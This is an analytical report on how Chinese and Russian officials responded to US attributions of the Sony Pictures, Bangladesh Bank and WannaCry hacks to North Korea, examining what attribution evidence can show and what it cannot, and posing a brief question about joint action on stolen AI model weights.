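# How China and Russia have answered Western claims that North Korea was behind major hacks, and what proof might support joint action on stolen AI models

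## How hacks are traced to a state, and how other governments can reply

Since 2014, the United States, Britain and several of their allies have publicly accused North Korea of large hacks, including those of the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014, Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. They also blame North Korea for WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide in 2017 and demanded payment to unlock them. Security researchers call the hackers behind several of these attacks the Lazarus Group, and Western governments tie that group to the North Korean state. China and Russia have responded to some of these accusations in several ways and left others unanswered.

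Attribution means identifying who carried out a hack. A government makes a public attribution when it openly names the state or group responsible. How much weight another government should give that attribution depends on how investigators traced the hack to a country and how much of that work they disclose.

### Machines, people and governments

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* divides attribution into three questions: which machines carried out the attack, which person was at the keyboard, and which party, whether a gang, a company or a government, bears ultimate responsibility.

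In an example Lin invented, someone takes control of a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man named George is controlling from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned having trouble with something at the same San Francisco site. An investigator could trace every machine, photograph George at his desk, and still not know whether to blame Greece, China, the gang or the Russian state. Lin argues that no settled international rule determines which of them is responsible, and that technical findings cannot provide such a rule.

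A state can be involved in a hack to different degrees. Lin uses a scale from the researcher Jason Healey, in which a state may forbid hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or carry it out with its own forces. Most people would call only the last two a state attack.

American officials treat this last step, linking the hackers to a government, as easier for North Korea than for most countries. At a White House briefing on WannaCry in December 2017, the homeland security adviser Thomas Bossert said that the hard part of attribution is often learning "who is operating the keyboard and on whose behalf". A reporter pointed out that an order from the leadership would not show up in the code, and Bossert agreed. Asked whether Pyongyang outsourced its hacking, he answered that everything in North Korea happens at the direction of its leaders. That is a judgement about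 how the country works, and nobody can confirm it by studying the malware. It may well be right, since a state that keeps most of its people off the internet has few freelance hackers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

One of the most detailed public examples is the American case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* (2018) links Park's group to the Sony, Bangladesh Bank and WannaCry attacks through shared code, accounts, aliases, relay computers and internet addresses. *United States of America v. Park Jin Hyok*, by the FBI agent Nathan Shields, draws on about 100 search warrants covering some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests for evidence to foreign countries. Its aim was to establish probable cause, the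 threshold for an arrest warrant. Park has never stood trial, so no court has tested the case against a defence.

Reused code is often the first clue. Programmers recycle their own work, so two malicious programs that share an unusual routine or the same encryption key probably share an author or a supplier. But people also steal, sell and publish code. And a match only links one hack to another, so it helps only if investigators have already identified the culprit in the earlier hack, and any mistake they made there carries over to the new case.

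Shared servers and accounts bring investigators closer to identifying people. Shields links email accounts that Park used under his own name for ordinary programming work to accounts that the hackers used under aliases to send malicious messages. Such links are strong evidence that one group ran several operations, but weaker evidence of who was typing at a given moment, because a thief can log in with somebody else's password. Lin compares this to a hit-and-run in which the police know whose car it was but not who drove it.

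An IP address, the number used to route internet traffic to a connection, can show which network the connection is on. Shields counts two blocks of addresses as North Korean. A company in Pyongyang holds one, of 1,024 addresses. The other, of 256, is registered to a company in China, though according to public sources North Korea has leased or used it since before it obtained its own block in about 2009. Anyone who looked up an address from the smaller block would therefore find a Chinese name. Hackers also relay their traffic through other people's hijacked computers, as George did with Karen's, so the victim sees only the relay. Investigators gain most when hackers make mistakes. James Comey (2015), then director of the FBI, said in *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat* that the Sony hackers several times failed to use their relays and connected directly from addresses that only North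 Koreans used. Even then, the address identifies the connection but not who was using it. Conversely, Bossert noted that hackers working for Pyongyang often operate from other countries.

Money trails matter most in thefts. Bank transfers lead to named accounts, though the names may be false. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of every payment, so anyone can follow stolen coins from one wallet to the next, but the ledger does not record who owns the wallets. Investigators need other evidence to identify an owner, such as an exchange's customer records. In 2017 Bossert was unsure how the United States would trace cryptocurrency into North Korea. Specialist companies now sell this kind of tracing. A money trail can link several thefts and suggest who profited without showing who ordered them.

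Intercepted communications and human informants are the evidence most likely to show directly that a state's leaders ordered an attack. Lin writes that if a spy in a senior leader's office reported such an order, that report and technical findings together could settle the question. American agencies reportedly had monitoring tools inside North Korean networks before the Sony attack. Governments guard this kind of evidence more closely than any other.

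Investigators also use softer clues. The practitioners' guide *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* lists the choice of victim and the apparent purpose of the attack alongside tools and infrastructure, and Comey said that FBI behavioural analysts had compared the Sony hackers' writing with messages from earlier North Korean attacks. None of these clues proves much alone. Lin suggests combining them, just as several radars that each detect a faint target in the same place are unlikely all to be wrong. This works only if the clues are independent. If three independent clues each have a 30 percent chance of misleading, the chance that all three mislead is under 3 percent, but it remains 30 percent if the only risk is that a single forger planted all three.

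### Planted clues

Hackers have tried to frame North Korea. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a program now called Olympic Destroyer wiped computers that supported the Games. Some researchers noticed similarities to Lazarus Group malware. Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, then published a more detailed analysis.

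The best clue was a "Rich header", a little-known record that Microsoft's programming tools write into a finished program, listing the tools and versions that built it. Somebody had copied the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component from an older Lazarus sample, which made it look as if the same programmers had built both on the same set-up. Kaspersky's analysts found that the header did not match the rest of the file. It listed Visual Studio 6, a toolkit from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist then, and its start-up code was of a kind that only the 2010 version produces. The analysts also found another version of the wiper, apparently built in a hurry just after the attack, in which the forger seems to have forgotten to swap the header.

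Securelist did not name the forger. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said the unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. American prosecutors charged six GRU officers, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. SecureWorld reported that John Demers, the Justice Department official who announced the case, said the group had taken steps to pin the attack on North Korea.

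The episode cuts both ways. An official in Beijing or Moscow who asks whether someone planted the clues is raising a real possibility. On the other hand, a convincing forgery has to be consistent all the way through, and this one was not. A Russian company exposed it, and published digital fingerprints of the files so that other researchers could find them and repeat the test. (Nobody can count the forgeries that worked.)

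### Why the best evidence stays secret

The most important evidence can rarely be checked in this way. In 2015, Comey said he wanted to show the public as much as he could of why the FBI blamed North Korea, while showing the hackers as little as he could of how it knew. He got the intelligence agencies to declassify the detail about the direct connections. Just Security observed that this made the Sony hackers, and perhaps others like them, less likely to be sloppy in the same way again.

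An outsider usually gets the conclusion, part of the evidence, and a statement of how sure the accuser is. The British officials who blamed the GRU unit for the Olympic attack said with "high confidence" that the probability was 95 percent or more. American intelligence agencies generally use "high confidence" to mean that a judgement rests on good information, though under their guidelines it can still be wrong. A foreign ministry can learn from the phrase what the analysts believe, but not whether the belief is justified. When security experts doubted the Sony attribution, Comey answered that "they don't have the facts that I have", which was no doubt true but left them unable to check his conclusion.

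Governments that trust each other can need less proof. Bossert said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis of WannaCry before they joined in blaming North Korea. Lin recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis the French president, Charles de Gaulle, declined to look at the American spy photographs because Kennedy's word was enough. Lin doubts that many governments would do the same now, after the false claims about Iraqi weapons and Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance. China and Russia have less reason than most governments to trust American claims.

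More disclosure would not necessarily change China's and Russia's answers. Lin thinks it highly unlikely that any amount of published evidence would make a state admit to a hack against its own interests, and a state with a partner to protect may be nearly as hard to persuade. A government that says it has been shown no proof can therefore be sincere or making an excuse. The wording alone does not settle which, so a report can reliably record only the kind of answer the government gave.

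### Six kinds of reply

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of reply | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence or "not aware" | Says nothing, or claims not to know of the matter | "I have not seen the report you mention." |
| Withheld judgement | Neither accepts nor denies the attribution, and asks for more facts | "We will draw conclusions once the facts are clear." |
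| Rejection of the evidence | Says that the accuser has offered no proof, or not enough | "Nothing published so far proves this." |
| Charge of politicisation | Says that the accusation serves a political purpose, whatever the evidence | "Washington wants an excuse for new sanctions." |
| Deflection | Turns to the accuser's own conduct | "Ask the Americans whom they hacked this year." |
| Rejection of the forum | Denies that the accusing body has any right to investigate or report | "That group has no mandate from anyone." |

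Officials often mix these responses. Wilson (2015), in *China's Position on the Sony Attack*, a staff report for a commission of the US Congress, found that Beijing had withheld judgement while also implying that the FBI's evidence was thin. The differences still matter for anyone who hopes to bring the two sides together. A government that withholds judgement can still be persuaded. Rejecting the evidence at least implies that better evidence would count, while calling the accusation political suggests that it would not. A government that rejects the forum might accept the same facts from a body it had helped to set up. Silence is the hardest to interpret, partly because a government may have made a statement that researchers failed to find.

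### Why Beijing's and Moscow's answers matter

China and Russia are North Korea's most important partners. China has had a treaty of mutual assistance with Pyongyang since 1961, and Russia signed a mutual-defence treaty with it in 2024. Wilson noted in 2015 that the state-owned China Unicom carried nearly all of North Korea's telecommunications, which is why Washington reportedly asked Beijing to help block further attacks after the Sony hack. As permanent members of the UN Security Council, China and Russia can each veto new sanctions, and in 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored the existing ones.

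Model weights may be a more valuable target for hackers than money or film studios' emails. Weights are the numbers that an AI system acquires in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, if those are suitable. If someone stole the weights of an advanced model, what proof, if any, would the United States, China and Russia all accept as grounds for acting together?

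## Sony Pictures, 2014: Beijing withholds judgement and Moscow says there is no proof

On 24 November 2014, employees of the Hollywood studio Sony Pictures arrived at work and found threats on their screens. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace had copied the company's files and wiped about 3,000 of its computers. Over the following weeks, the group published unreleased films, employees' medical records and executives' emails. Suspicion soon fell on North Korea because Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits two Americans to kill the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. That June, North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations had called the film an act of war.

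The hackers' early behaviour did not quite fit their apparent motive. DeSimone and Horton (2017), in *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas*, note that the hackers at first mentioned neither the film nor North Korea, and that three days before the attack someone had emailed Sony's executives to demand money. The threats turned to the film only later. On 16 December the group warned cinemas to "remember the 11th of September 2001". The five largest chains in North America dropped the film within a day, and Sony cancelled its Christmas release.

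### The FBI's case

The FBI blamed the North Korean government on 19 December, and President Obama repeated the charge the same day, the first time an American president had formally accused a foreign state of a cyber attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* contains the FBI's statement, which gives three reasons. The program that wiped Sony's computers shared lines of code, encryption methods and ways of deleting data with malware that the FBI already attributed to North Korea. Several internet addresses tied to known North Korean infrastructure had exchanged traffic with addresses written into the wiping program. The tools also resembled those used in the DarkSeoul attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013, which the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

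The similarities in code and tools are evidence against North Korea only if the FBI had correctly identified who carried out the earlier attacks, and it offered no evidence for that. The traffic between addresses is a more direct link. Anyone with a copy of the wiping program could find the addresses written into it, but the FBI's statement did not list the North Korean addresses or include records of the traffic, so outsiders could not confirm that the two sets of addresses had been in contact. The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources and methods.

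Security companies had already compared the code themselves. Some named North Korea in the first week of December, partly because the Sony and DarkSeoul hackers had both erased the records a computer needs to start up, which was then an uncommon tactic. One comparison that DeSimone and Horton cite, by the Russian company Kaspersky, referred in its title to a "Mystery North Korean Actor".

Britain supported the FBI at once, but cautiously. In a Foreign Office (2014) statement, the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, condemned the attack and said the American findings seemed to provide further evidence of North Korea's disregard for international norms.

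### Pyongyang offers a joint investigation

On 20 December an unnamed spokesman for North Korea's foreign ministry denied the charge and proposed a joint investigation with the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea proposes joint probe over Sony hacking* (2014), he said that Washington had no specific evidence and that North Korea could prove its innocence "without resorting to torture, as the CIA does". He threatened serious consequences if the Americans refused. In the passages that news agencies quoted, he did not explain what the proof was, which records North Korea would open or who would run the inquiry.

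The White House answered the same day that it stood by the FBI, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *U.S. rejects North Korean call for joint probe of hacking attacks* (2014). At a briefing on 22 December, a reporter asked Marie Harf, a State Department spokeswoman, about North Korea's call for a joint probe. "If they want to help here," she said, "they can admit their culpability and compensate Sony" (transcript reposted by ENEWSPF, 2014). Another reporter asked whether American sanctions would allow Sony to take North Korean money, and Harf said she would ask the lawyers.

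Washington had good reasons to refuse a joint inquiry, which would have shown the main suspect how the FBI had traced it and let North Korean officials decide which machines and people in Pyongyang the Americans saw. But Harf in effect required North Korea to confess before it could take part, and no American counter-offer, such as a review by a neutral third country, is publicly known. That made it easy for North Korea's friends to present Pyongyang as the side that wanted the facts.

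### Beijing asks for facts

*North Korea says it did not hack Sony* (Kim and Holland, 2014) reported that American officials had meanwhile begun talks with Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They wanted the most help from China, since nearly all of North Korea's internet traffic passed through Chinese networks. One official told the New York Times that Washington wanted "a blocking action" that would cripple North Korea's ability to carry out attacks; China-US Focus' *China Ignores US Call for Cooperation on North Korean Cyber Attacks* (2014) repeated the remark. This was a large request, because the United States was asking China to act against an ally within about a day of the FBI's short public summary of its reasons for blaming North Korea. Harf said American officials had also shared information with China, but she did not say what it was.

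John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, telephoned China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, on 21 December. Wang told him that China opposed any country or individual using facilities in a second country to attack a third, according to *China against all forms of cyber attacks, cyberterrorism* (2014), a report by the official Xinhua agency in China Daily. Some Americans suspected that North Koreans had attacked Sony through Chinese networks, and Wang's wording fits that suspicion. But he did not blame North Korea, and his wording let him condemn the practice without accepting that anyone had engaged in it.

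Answering questions the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said, in the Associated Press's translation, "I think to arrive at any conclusion, sufficient facts and evidence are needed". The AP reported that she was warning against suggesting, without enough evidence, that the hackers had used China as a platform, so by "conclusion" she may have meant one about China's role as much as North Korea's. Reuters, perhaps translating the same sentence, reported that she asked for a full accounting of "the facts and foundation" before any conclusion was reached.

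The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, ran the Reuters report as *No hack proof against N Korea* (2014), and the report's opening sentence attributed the same claim to China. Neither quotation supports it. Saying that there is no proof means assessing the FBI's evidence and rejecting it. Hua withheld judgement, although asking for sufficient facts three days after the FBI published its reasons does imply that those reasons fall short. Reuters reported that Japan, one of America's closest partners in Asia, also stopped short of blaming Pyongyang, though it strongly condemned the attack.

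On 23 December she called reports that China had helped the hackers "irresponsible" and urged the United States and North Korea to talk to each other, according to China Daily's *China calls hacking allegations irresponsible* (2014). These remarks did not endorse the joint investigation. Judging by a headline that ChinaFile (2014) listed, Bloomberg had reported that China was examining the American claims for itself. No published result of any such examination has come to light.

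Hua gave her fullest answer on 24 December. In Xinhua's translation, published by China Daily as *China urges restraint over alleged Sony hacking* (2014), she said that cyber attacks tend to be anonymous and transnational, and that "we must have full, professional and complete facts before making any conclusions". She asked all parties for restraint and said that China would judge only on the facts and deal with cyber attacks under international law and its own law.

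This is an early statement of a standard of evidence, at least in outline, and Hua gave a sensible reason for it. The forged North Korean clues in the 2018 Olympic attack later supported her reasoning. She also implied that China could reach a conclusion based on facts.

Still, no investigator could work to such a standard. Hua did not specify whether the facts had to identify the machines, the hackers or the government behind them. "Professional" suggests technical experts, but she did not say whose, or whether the FBI's counted. "Complete" is even harder to satisfy, since nobody ever has the complete facts about a hack. Courts deal with incomplete facts by setting a threshold, such as probable cause for an arrest or proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction, but Hua set none. She also did not ask for any particular evidence, such as server logs, or indicate whether a private briefing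 would be enough. A government could use this standard to avoid ever reaching a conclusion, though a sincere government might have used the same words in the first week, before it knew what to ask for.

On 2 January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten people, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *Sony, “The Interview”, and new US sanctions*. Reuters' *China urges "relevant parties" to avoid tension on Korean peninsula* (2015) reports that Hua responded three days later. She hoped that "relevant parties" would act with caution and avoid making things worse. She did not discuss the hack or the evidence in the remarks Reuters quoted.

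At the same briefing, Hua was also asked about news reports that a deserter from North Korea's army had killed four Chinese people during a robbery in the border city of Helong. She said that China had protested to Pyongyang and that Chinese police would handle the case. Beijing could evidently complain about North Koreans in public when the victims were Chinese and its own police had the facts, although blaming a deserter does an ally much less harm than blaming its government.

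### Moscow goes further

Alexander Lukashevich, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesman, was blunter on 25 December. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, he said that the American side "has not given any direct evidence to justify the claims". *Russia calls North Korea's anger over Sony hack 'understandable'* (Isachenkov, 2014) reported this as a failure to offer any proof, which is again stronger than the quotation. The FBI's published grounds were all circumstantial, and a lawyer could agree that none was direct evidence and still find them persuasive together. Lukashevich did not explain what would count as direct evidence of a hack, and there may be none short of a confession, an informant or an intercepted order. Neither agency reported him discussing the code comparisons, one of which a Russian company had published three weeks earlier.

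Even so, he was rejecting the evidence, while Hua had only withheld judgement. He also took North Korea's side, which she had not done. He called the idea of the film "aggressively scandalous" and Pyongyang's angry reaction to it very understandable, though he did not defend the hack. He described American threats of revenge and calls for other countries to condemn North Korea as "counterproductive and dangerous". Obama had promised a proportional response, and on 22 December North Korea's internet had failed for about eight hours. DeSimone and Horton judge the evidence of American involvement inconclusive. Harf would say only that of the American responses "some will be seen, some may not be seen".

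Lukashevich welcomed the proposed joint investigation, saying it could ease tensions and showed Pyongyang's "sincere desire" to study the matter in detail. Neither agency reported that Russia had offered experts or evidence of its own.

He also complained, with some justification, that Washington had broken up a joint American-Russian commission in which specialists dealt with threats of this kind. The United States had suspended the commission's work earlier that year, after Russia seized Crimea. China had suspended a working group on cyber security with the United States in May, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. By December, two of the places where American specialists might have quietly gone over the Sony evidence with Russian or Chinese ones had closed.

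### Western doubts and Comey's answer

Many Western specialists doubted the FBI as well. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote on 22 December that he was deeply sceptical, and as late as 5 January he suggested that Russian citizens might be responsible. Jaime Blasco, of the security firm AlienVault, objected that "you can fake everything" online. DeSimone and Horton found that several commentators recalled the false claims about Iraqi weapons and distrusted the government on principle.

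The blog Rogers Park Bench (2014) reports that Sam Glines, who ran the security company Norse, told CNN on 27 December that North Korea was "unequivocally" not behind the attack. A colleague of his soon pointed to disgruntled employees, who would have carried it out in stages from as early as July. On this theory, North Korea only praised the hack once it became public.

These doubts called for different answers. More evidence could persuade someone like Schneier, who thought the FBI had shown too little. Answering Norse's theory required evidence about particular former employees. Blasco's objection applies to nearly any technical evidence anyone could publish. Kevin Mandia, whose company Sony had hired to investigate, later observed that Obama's statement had changed the public question from whether North Korea did it to whether people believed the president. Beijing and Moscow were always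 unlikely to believe him.

On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, Comey, disclosed that the hackers had connected directly from North Korean internet addresses. He said a team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for other explanations and had also concluded that North Korea was responsible. He admitted that the FBI was still working out how the hackers had got into Sony's network, though deceptive emails sent as late as September seemed the likely route. The next day Admiral Mike Rogers, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, confirmed that his agency had helped the FBI to study the malware and compare the attack with the same hackers' earlier activity.

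The direct connections were the best evidence that any American official had made public, because they did not depend on who had carried out DarkSeoul. They went some way towards meeting Lukashevich's complaint. But Comey published no addresses, times or logs, and the people who had searched for rival explanations all worked for the American government. An outsider had more to consider but no way to test it. (The FBI supplied far more detail in its 2018 criminal complaint.)

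No Chinese or Russian reply to Comey's new evidence has come to light. Wilson cited Comey's speech in the congressional commission's staff report of 14 January and still described China as withholding judgement. If a lack of facts had been the main obstacle, this would have been a natural time for Beijing or Moscow to explain what was still missing. Their silence counts only slightly against them, because spokesmen often say nothing about a subject until a reporter asks.

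By September 2015 Schneier had changed his mind and accepted that North Korea was responsible. DeSimone and Horton attribute this to the NSA's involvement and to a New York Times report that the agency had been inside North Korean networks before the attack. If they are right, he was persuaded less by evidence he could check than by the reputation of the people who had seen it. China and Russia were unlikely to be persuaded the same way, because they were targets of the NSA and resented the ability to break into foreign networks that impressed American technical experts.

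### Why the commission's staff expected no Chinese help

Wilson gave three reasons for thinking that China was unlikely to cooperate against North Korea. They do not all carry the same weight.

One reason was the poor state of relations. China had suspended the working group, attempts to restart talks had failed, and after Snowden's disclosures China regarded American complaints about hacking as hypocritical. This explains much of China's response in December 2014, when helping Washington would have meant endorsing a limit that China had no part in setting. But DeSimone and Horton, writing in 2017, report that Chinese economic espionage against the United States had since fallen sharply, and they think diplomacy may have been partly responsible. If bad relations were the main obstacle, China should have become more willing to discuss North Korean hacking as relations improved.

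Wilson also pointed to China's refusal to judge the attribution, and compared it to 2010, when China would not blame North Korea for sinking a South Korean warship or shelling a South Korean island. The refusal alone describes China's position more than it explains it. The precedents are more telling, especially the shelling. North Korea denied sinking the ship, so China could plead uncertainty, but it admitted shelling the island, claiming provocation, and China still assigned no blame. This is the strongest sign in Wilson's report that better evidence about Sony might not have changed China's response, though two cases are limited evidence.

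Wilson's remaining argument was that China was suppressing reports of the hack at home, which would be odd if it were preparing to condemn North Korea. The only source for this is a CNN report, and other evidence shows that the suppression was patchy at best. Wilson's own notes cite a 22 December Chinese-language article from Huanqiu, a state-run news site, about a South Korean claim that North Korea had built a network of some 1,000 people in China. Kim and Holland quote a Beijing-run newspaper that attacked the film's "vicious mocking of Kim" as cultural arrogance. Chinese editors could evidently cover at least parts of the quarrel. Even thorough censorship would fit several motives, including a wish to keep the public from asking about North Korean hackers inside China.

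That last worry deserves more weight than Wilson gave it. Some reports placed a North Korean hacking unit in the Chinese city of Shenyang, and a US senator argued that China must have been involved or at least have known. Wilson found no substantive evidence for either claim, and Obama said there was no sign of another country's involvement. But Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist Wilson interviewed, pointed out that China would bear some responsibility if it had knowingly let North Korean hackers work from Shenyang. Accepting the FBI's conclusion would therefore have invited questions about China's own conduct. Hua's answers are consistent with that concern. On 22 and 23 December she objected to talk of a Chinese role, and the foreign ministry also promptly criticised the senator's remark.

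Wilson's forecast seems to have been right. China is not known to have taken any public step to block North Korean hackers after the Sony attack, although it could have pressed Pyongyang in private.

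## Bangladesh Bank, 2016 to 2021: detailed evidence and few official replies

In December 2014 Beijing asked for full facts about the Sony hack. Almost four years later, American prosecutors published a 172-page criminal complaint covering Sony, WannaCry and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. If China and Russia had held back because the evidence was thin, this complaint was more likely than most documents to change their positions.

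The thieves struck in early February 2016. According to the *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), they had kept hidden access to Bangladesh Bank's network since at least March 2015. They used it to reach the bank's computer for SWIFT, the network over which banks send each other payment instructions. Posing as bank staff, they sent 35 transfer orders worth about $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept dollars. Most of the orders failed, and a bank in Sri Lanka stopped a payment of $20 million, but $81 million reached accounts in Manila opened nine months earlier in the names of fictitious people. The money then disappeared into the Philippine casino industry, and Bangladesh had not recovered most of it by 2018.

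### A denial about Chinese hackers

Early suspicion fell on China. In March 2016 central bank officials in Dhaka spoke of "suspected Chinese hackers", according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Hackers steal $100M from Bangladesh bank*. On 6 April Ralph Recto, a Philippine senator, told Reuters that the hackers were probably Chinese. He admitted he could not prove it and was only "connecting the dots". A casino operator had told a Senate hearing that two gamblers, one from Beijing and one from Macau, had brought the money into the Philippines. The gamblers' link to China was weak evidence of who carried out the hack, since thieves often leave the laundering to others.

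The same day, Lu Kang, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called Recto's suggestion "complete nonsense" and "really irresponsible". This is Beijing's sharpest recorded statement about the theft, but Lu was answering a claim about Chinese hackers, not defending Pyongyang.

Recto replied the next day in a Philippine Senate press release that he was accusing Chinese citizens, not their government, and that China should help Interpol identify the hackers (*Recto*, 2016). So Beijing had reacted within hours to an accusation against private citizens, made by a foreign politician who offered little evidence.

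### From suspicion to charges

Private companies published evidence long before the American government accused anyone. In April 2016, the British defence company BAE Systems described malware written specifically for Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system (Segal, 2016, *Cyber Week in Review*). Other researchers connected the theft to the Sony hackers, though some experts disagreed.

On 21 March 2017 Richard Ledgett, deputy director of the NSA, said at a public discussion that if the researchers were right, "that means that a nation state is robbing banks". When the moderator asked whether he believed that states were now robbing banks, he said, "I do." According to *NSA official points the finger at North Korea in Bangladesh bank heist* (2017), he told the magazine Foreign Policy that "the public case was well-made", but he disclosed none of the NSA's own evidence. His remarks were not a formal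 attribution, though he was unlikely to praise the researchers' work if the NSA's secret evidence contradicted it.

The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that prosecutors were preparing cases that would accuse North Korea of directing the theft. Fortune's *U.S. May Accuse North Korea in Bangladesh Cyber Heist* (2017) repeated the report, including the detail that the charges would target alleged Chinese middlemen. An English-language search found neither a Chinese reply nor the transcripts of the foreign ministry's briefings that week. DW's *FBI suspects North Korea in New York/Bangladesh heist* (2017) reported that a police investigator in Dhaka had said officials inside the bank deliberately exposed its computers to the hackers. Even if he was right, North Korea could still be responsible, because foreign hackers can have help from insiders.

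The Justice Department unsealed its criminal complaint against the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok on 6 September 2018. Shields had sworn it on 8 June, four days before President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) noted that the United States was now treating North Korean hackers as it had treated Chinese, Russian and Iranian ones.

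In February 2021 prosecutors in Los Angeles unsealed a wider indictment charging Park and two other North Koreans, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, with conspiring to steal and extort more than $1.3 billion. Prosecutors said all three belonged to units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean military intelligence agency, and had at times worked from other countries, including China and Russia. A grand jury has to approve an indictment, whereas a single judge can approve a complaint, but both require probable cause.

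### How the complaint links the three hacks

Email accounts provide the first link between Sony and Bangladesh Bank. In September 2014 somebody used a Google account in the name of Watson Henny to register for a file-sharing service at Sony Pictures. By June 2015 the account's address book contained 37 email addresses at Bangladesh Bank.

A second Google account, yardgen, had a similar history. In September 2014 its user copied a genuine security alert from Facebook, changed the link, addressed the message to an actor in *The Interview* and sent it to another of the group's accounts as a test. In January 2015 someone using yardgen emailed 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant and offering a link to a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. Two belonged to recipients of the email, and the third to a person in Watson Henny's address book.

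The account that received the test message, tty198410, connects the other two. It was Watson Henny's recovery address, which a provider can use to help someone who has lost a password. Shields also reports that shared devices had opened all three accounts. Two unconnected gangs would hardly share computers and a recovery address. (His definition of a device does include a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, so a match need not mean that the FBI had identified a particular laptop.)

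The complaint also explains how the hackers probably got into Sony's network, which the FBI was still trying to establish in January 2015. Shields traces the breach to an email that a Sony employee received on 25 September 2014, with a link to malware disguised as a video. Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony's systems seven times contacted a Chinese internet address, one of five written into the malware.

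Other records also lead to Pyongyang. From early 2014 to the end of 2015, the group's activity came from four IP addresses in the North Korean block. By late March 2016, the activity from all four had moved to new addresses, each higher than the old one by the same number. This shift would be expected if a single organisation had renumbered its network, but would be an odd coincidence if the users were unrelated. Someone at one of the original four addresses had scanned a Sony server two months before the attack on Sony became visible. Another address was used both for hacking and to open accounts in the programmers' real names.

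While trying to log in to Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT computer, one of the thieves entered the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account there. The FBI found that the exchange's network had been looking up web domains that the hackers controlled. The device that managed those domains also managed two others, which were found in the memory of a computer at the bank. Shields concludes that the hackers were breaking into both places at once and mixed up their victims. He concedes that the FBI does not know why the exchange's network looked up the domains, and that the exchange's security staff may have been testing a suspicious link.

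Malware also links the Bangladesh Bank theft to other attacks. One program at the bank had an unusual routine for destroying files, which overwrote them with random data, renamed them with random lower-case letters and then deleted them. The FBI found the same routine in malware from banks in Vietnam and the Philippines. It was also in a file that an unknown person had uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware library, and that file shared its underlying framework with a worm from Sony's network. This link between Sony and the bank therefore depends on a file of unknown origin. Investigators were able to recover some of the bank's malware because staff happened to switch the server off the day before one program was timed to destroy itself, at 6 a.m. on 6 February.

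A more telling clue is a table of encryption codes that some malware samples contained but never used. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of codes for the encryption methods it can use. Some of the hackers' programs imitated this message to disguise their traffic, choosing 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 codes at random from a table of 75. An early version of WannaCry, from February 2017, also used the table. Three malware samples from Sony and samples from two Asian banks contained the same table but no instructions that used it. Shields infers that the programmers worked from one private library of code and sometimes included the table by accident.

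Someone could easily have copied the table into WannaCry to frame the Sony hackers, as the forger of Olympic Destroyer copied a header. But WannaCry also contained the working routine that used the table, and the FBI found that routine in other malware from the group. Shields argues that without the original source code, a programmer would struggle to extract such a routine from a finished program and rebuild it with so few changes.

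The thieves also used a 24-character password to install a hidden program at Bangladesh Bank, and its last 21 characters matched a password from another hack. The match cannot plausibly be a coincidence. But it links the theft to North Korea only if an unnamed foreign agency was right that North Koreans carried out the other hack.

WannaCry appeared in three versions in 2017, and Shields first argues that the same people wrote them all. Their main components were nearly identical, and nobody appears to have published the source code of the first two. Whoever cashed out the ransoms from the March and May versions used browsers with identical identification strings. Shields then ties the versions to the older hacks. One victim's network contained both the February version and two variants of a malware family that security researchers had linked to the Sony hack. A computer that helped control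 the spread of the next version had also been used to log in to an account that sent fake CVs to banks in Bangladesh. Someone using a North Korean IP address had been reading about the software flaw that the May version exploited, but this proves little by itself because many security researchers were reading about it too.

The accounts in Park's own name date from when he worked in Dalian, a Chinese port city, for some time between 2011 and 2013. His employer, Chosun Expo, had a team of programmers there who did ordinary work for foreign clients, some of whom knew they were hiring North Koreans. Several connections link these accounts to tty198410 and the hackers' other aliases. Shields accepts that Park may not have been the only user, and thinks Park had gone home before the Sony attack. To link the group to the North Korean government, prosecutors rely on their claim that Chosun Expo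 was a front company affiliated with a military intelligence unit called Lab 110.

### Which links can an outsider check?

| Evidence | What it connects | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Table of encryption codes | Sony, several banks and early WannaCry | Anyone with the malware samples |
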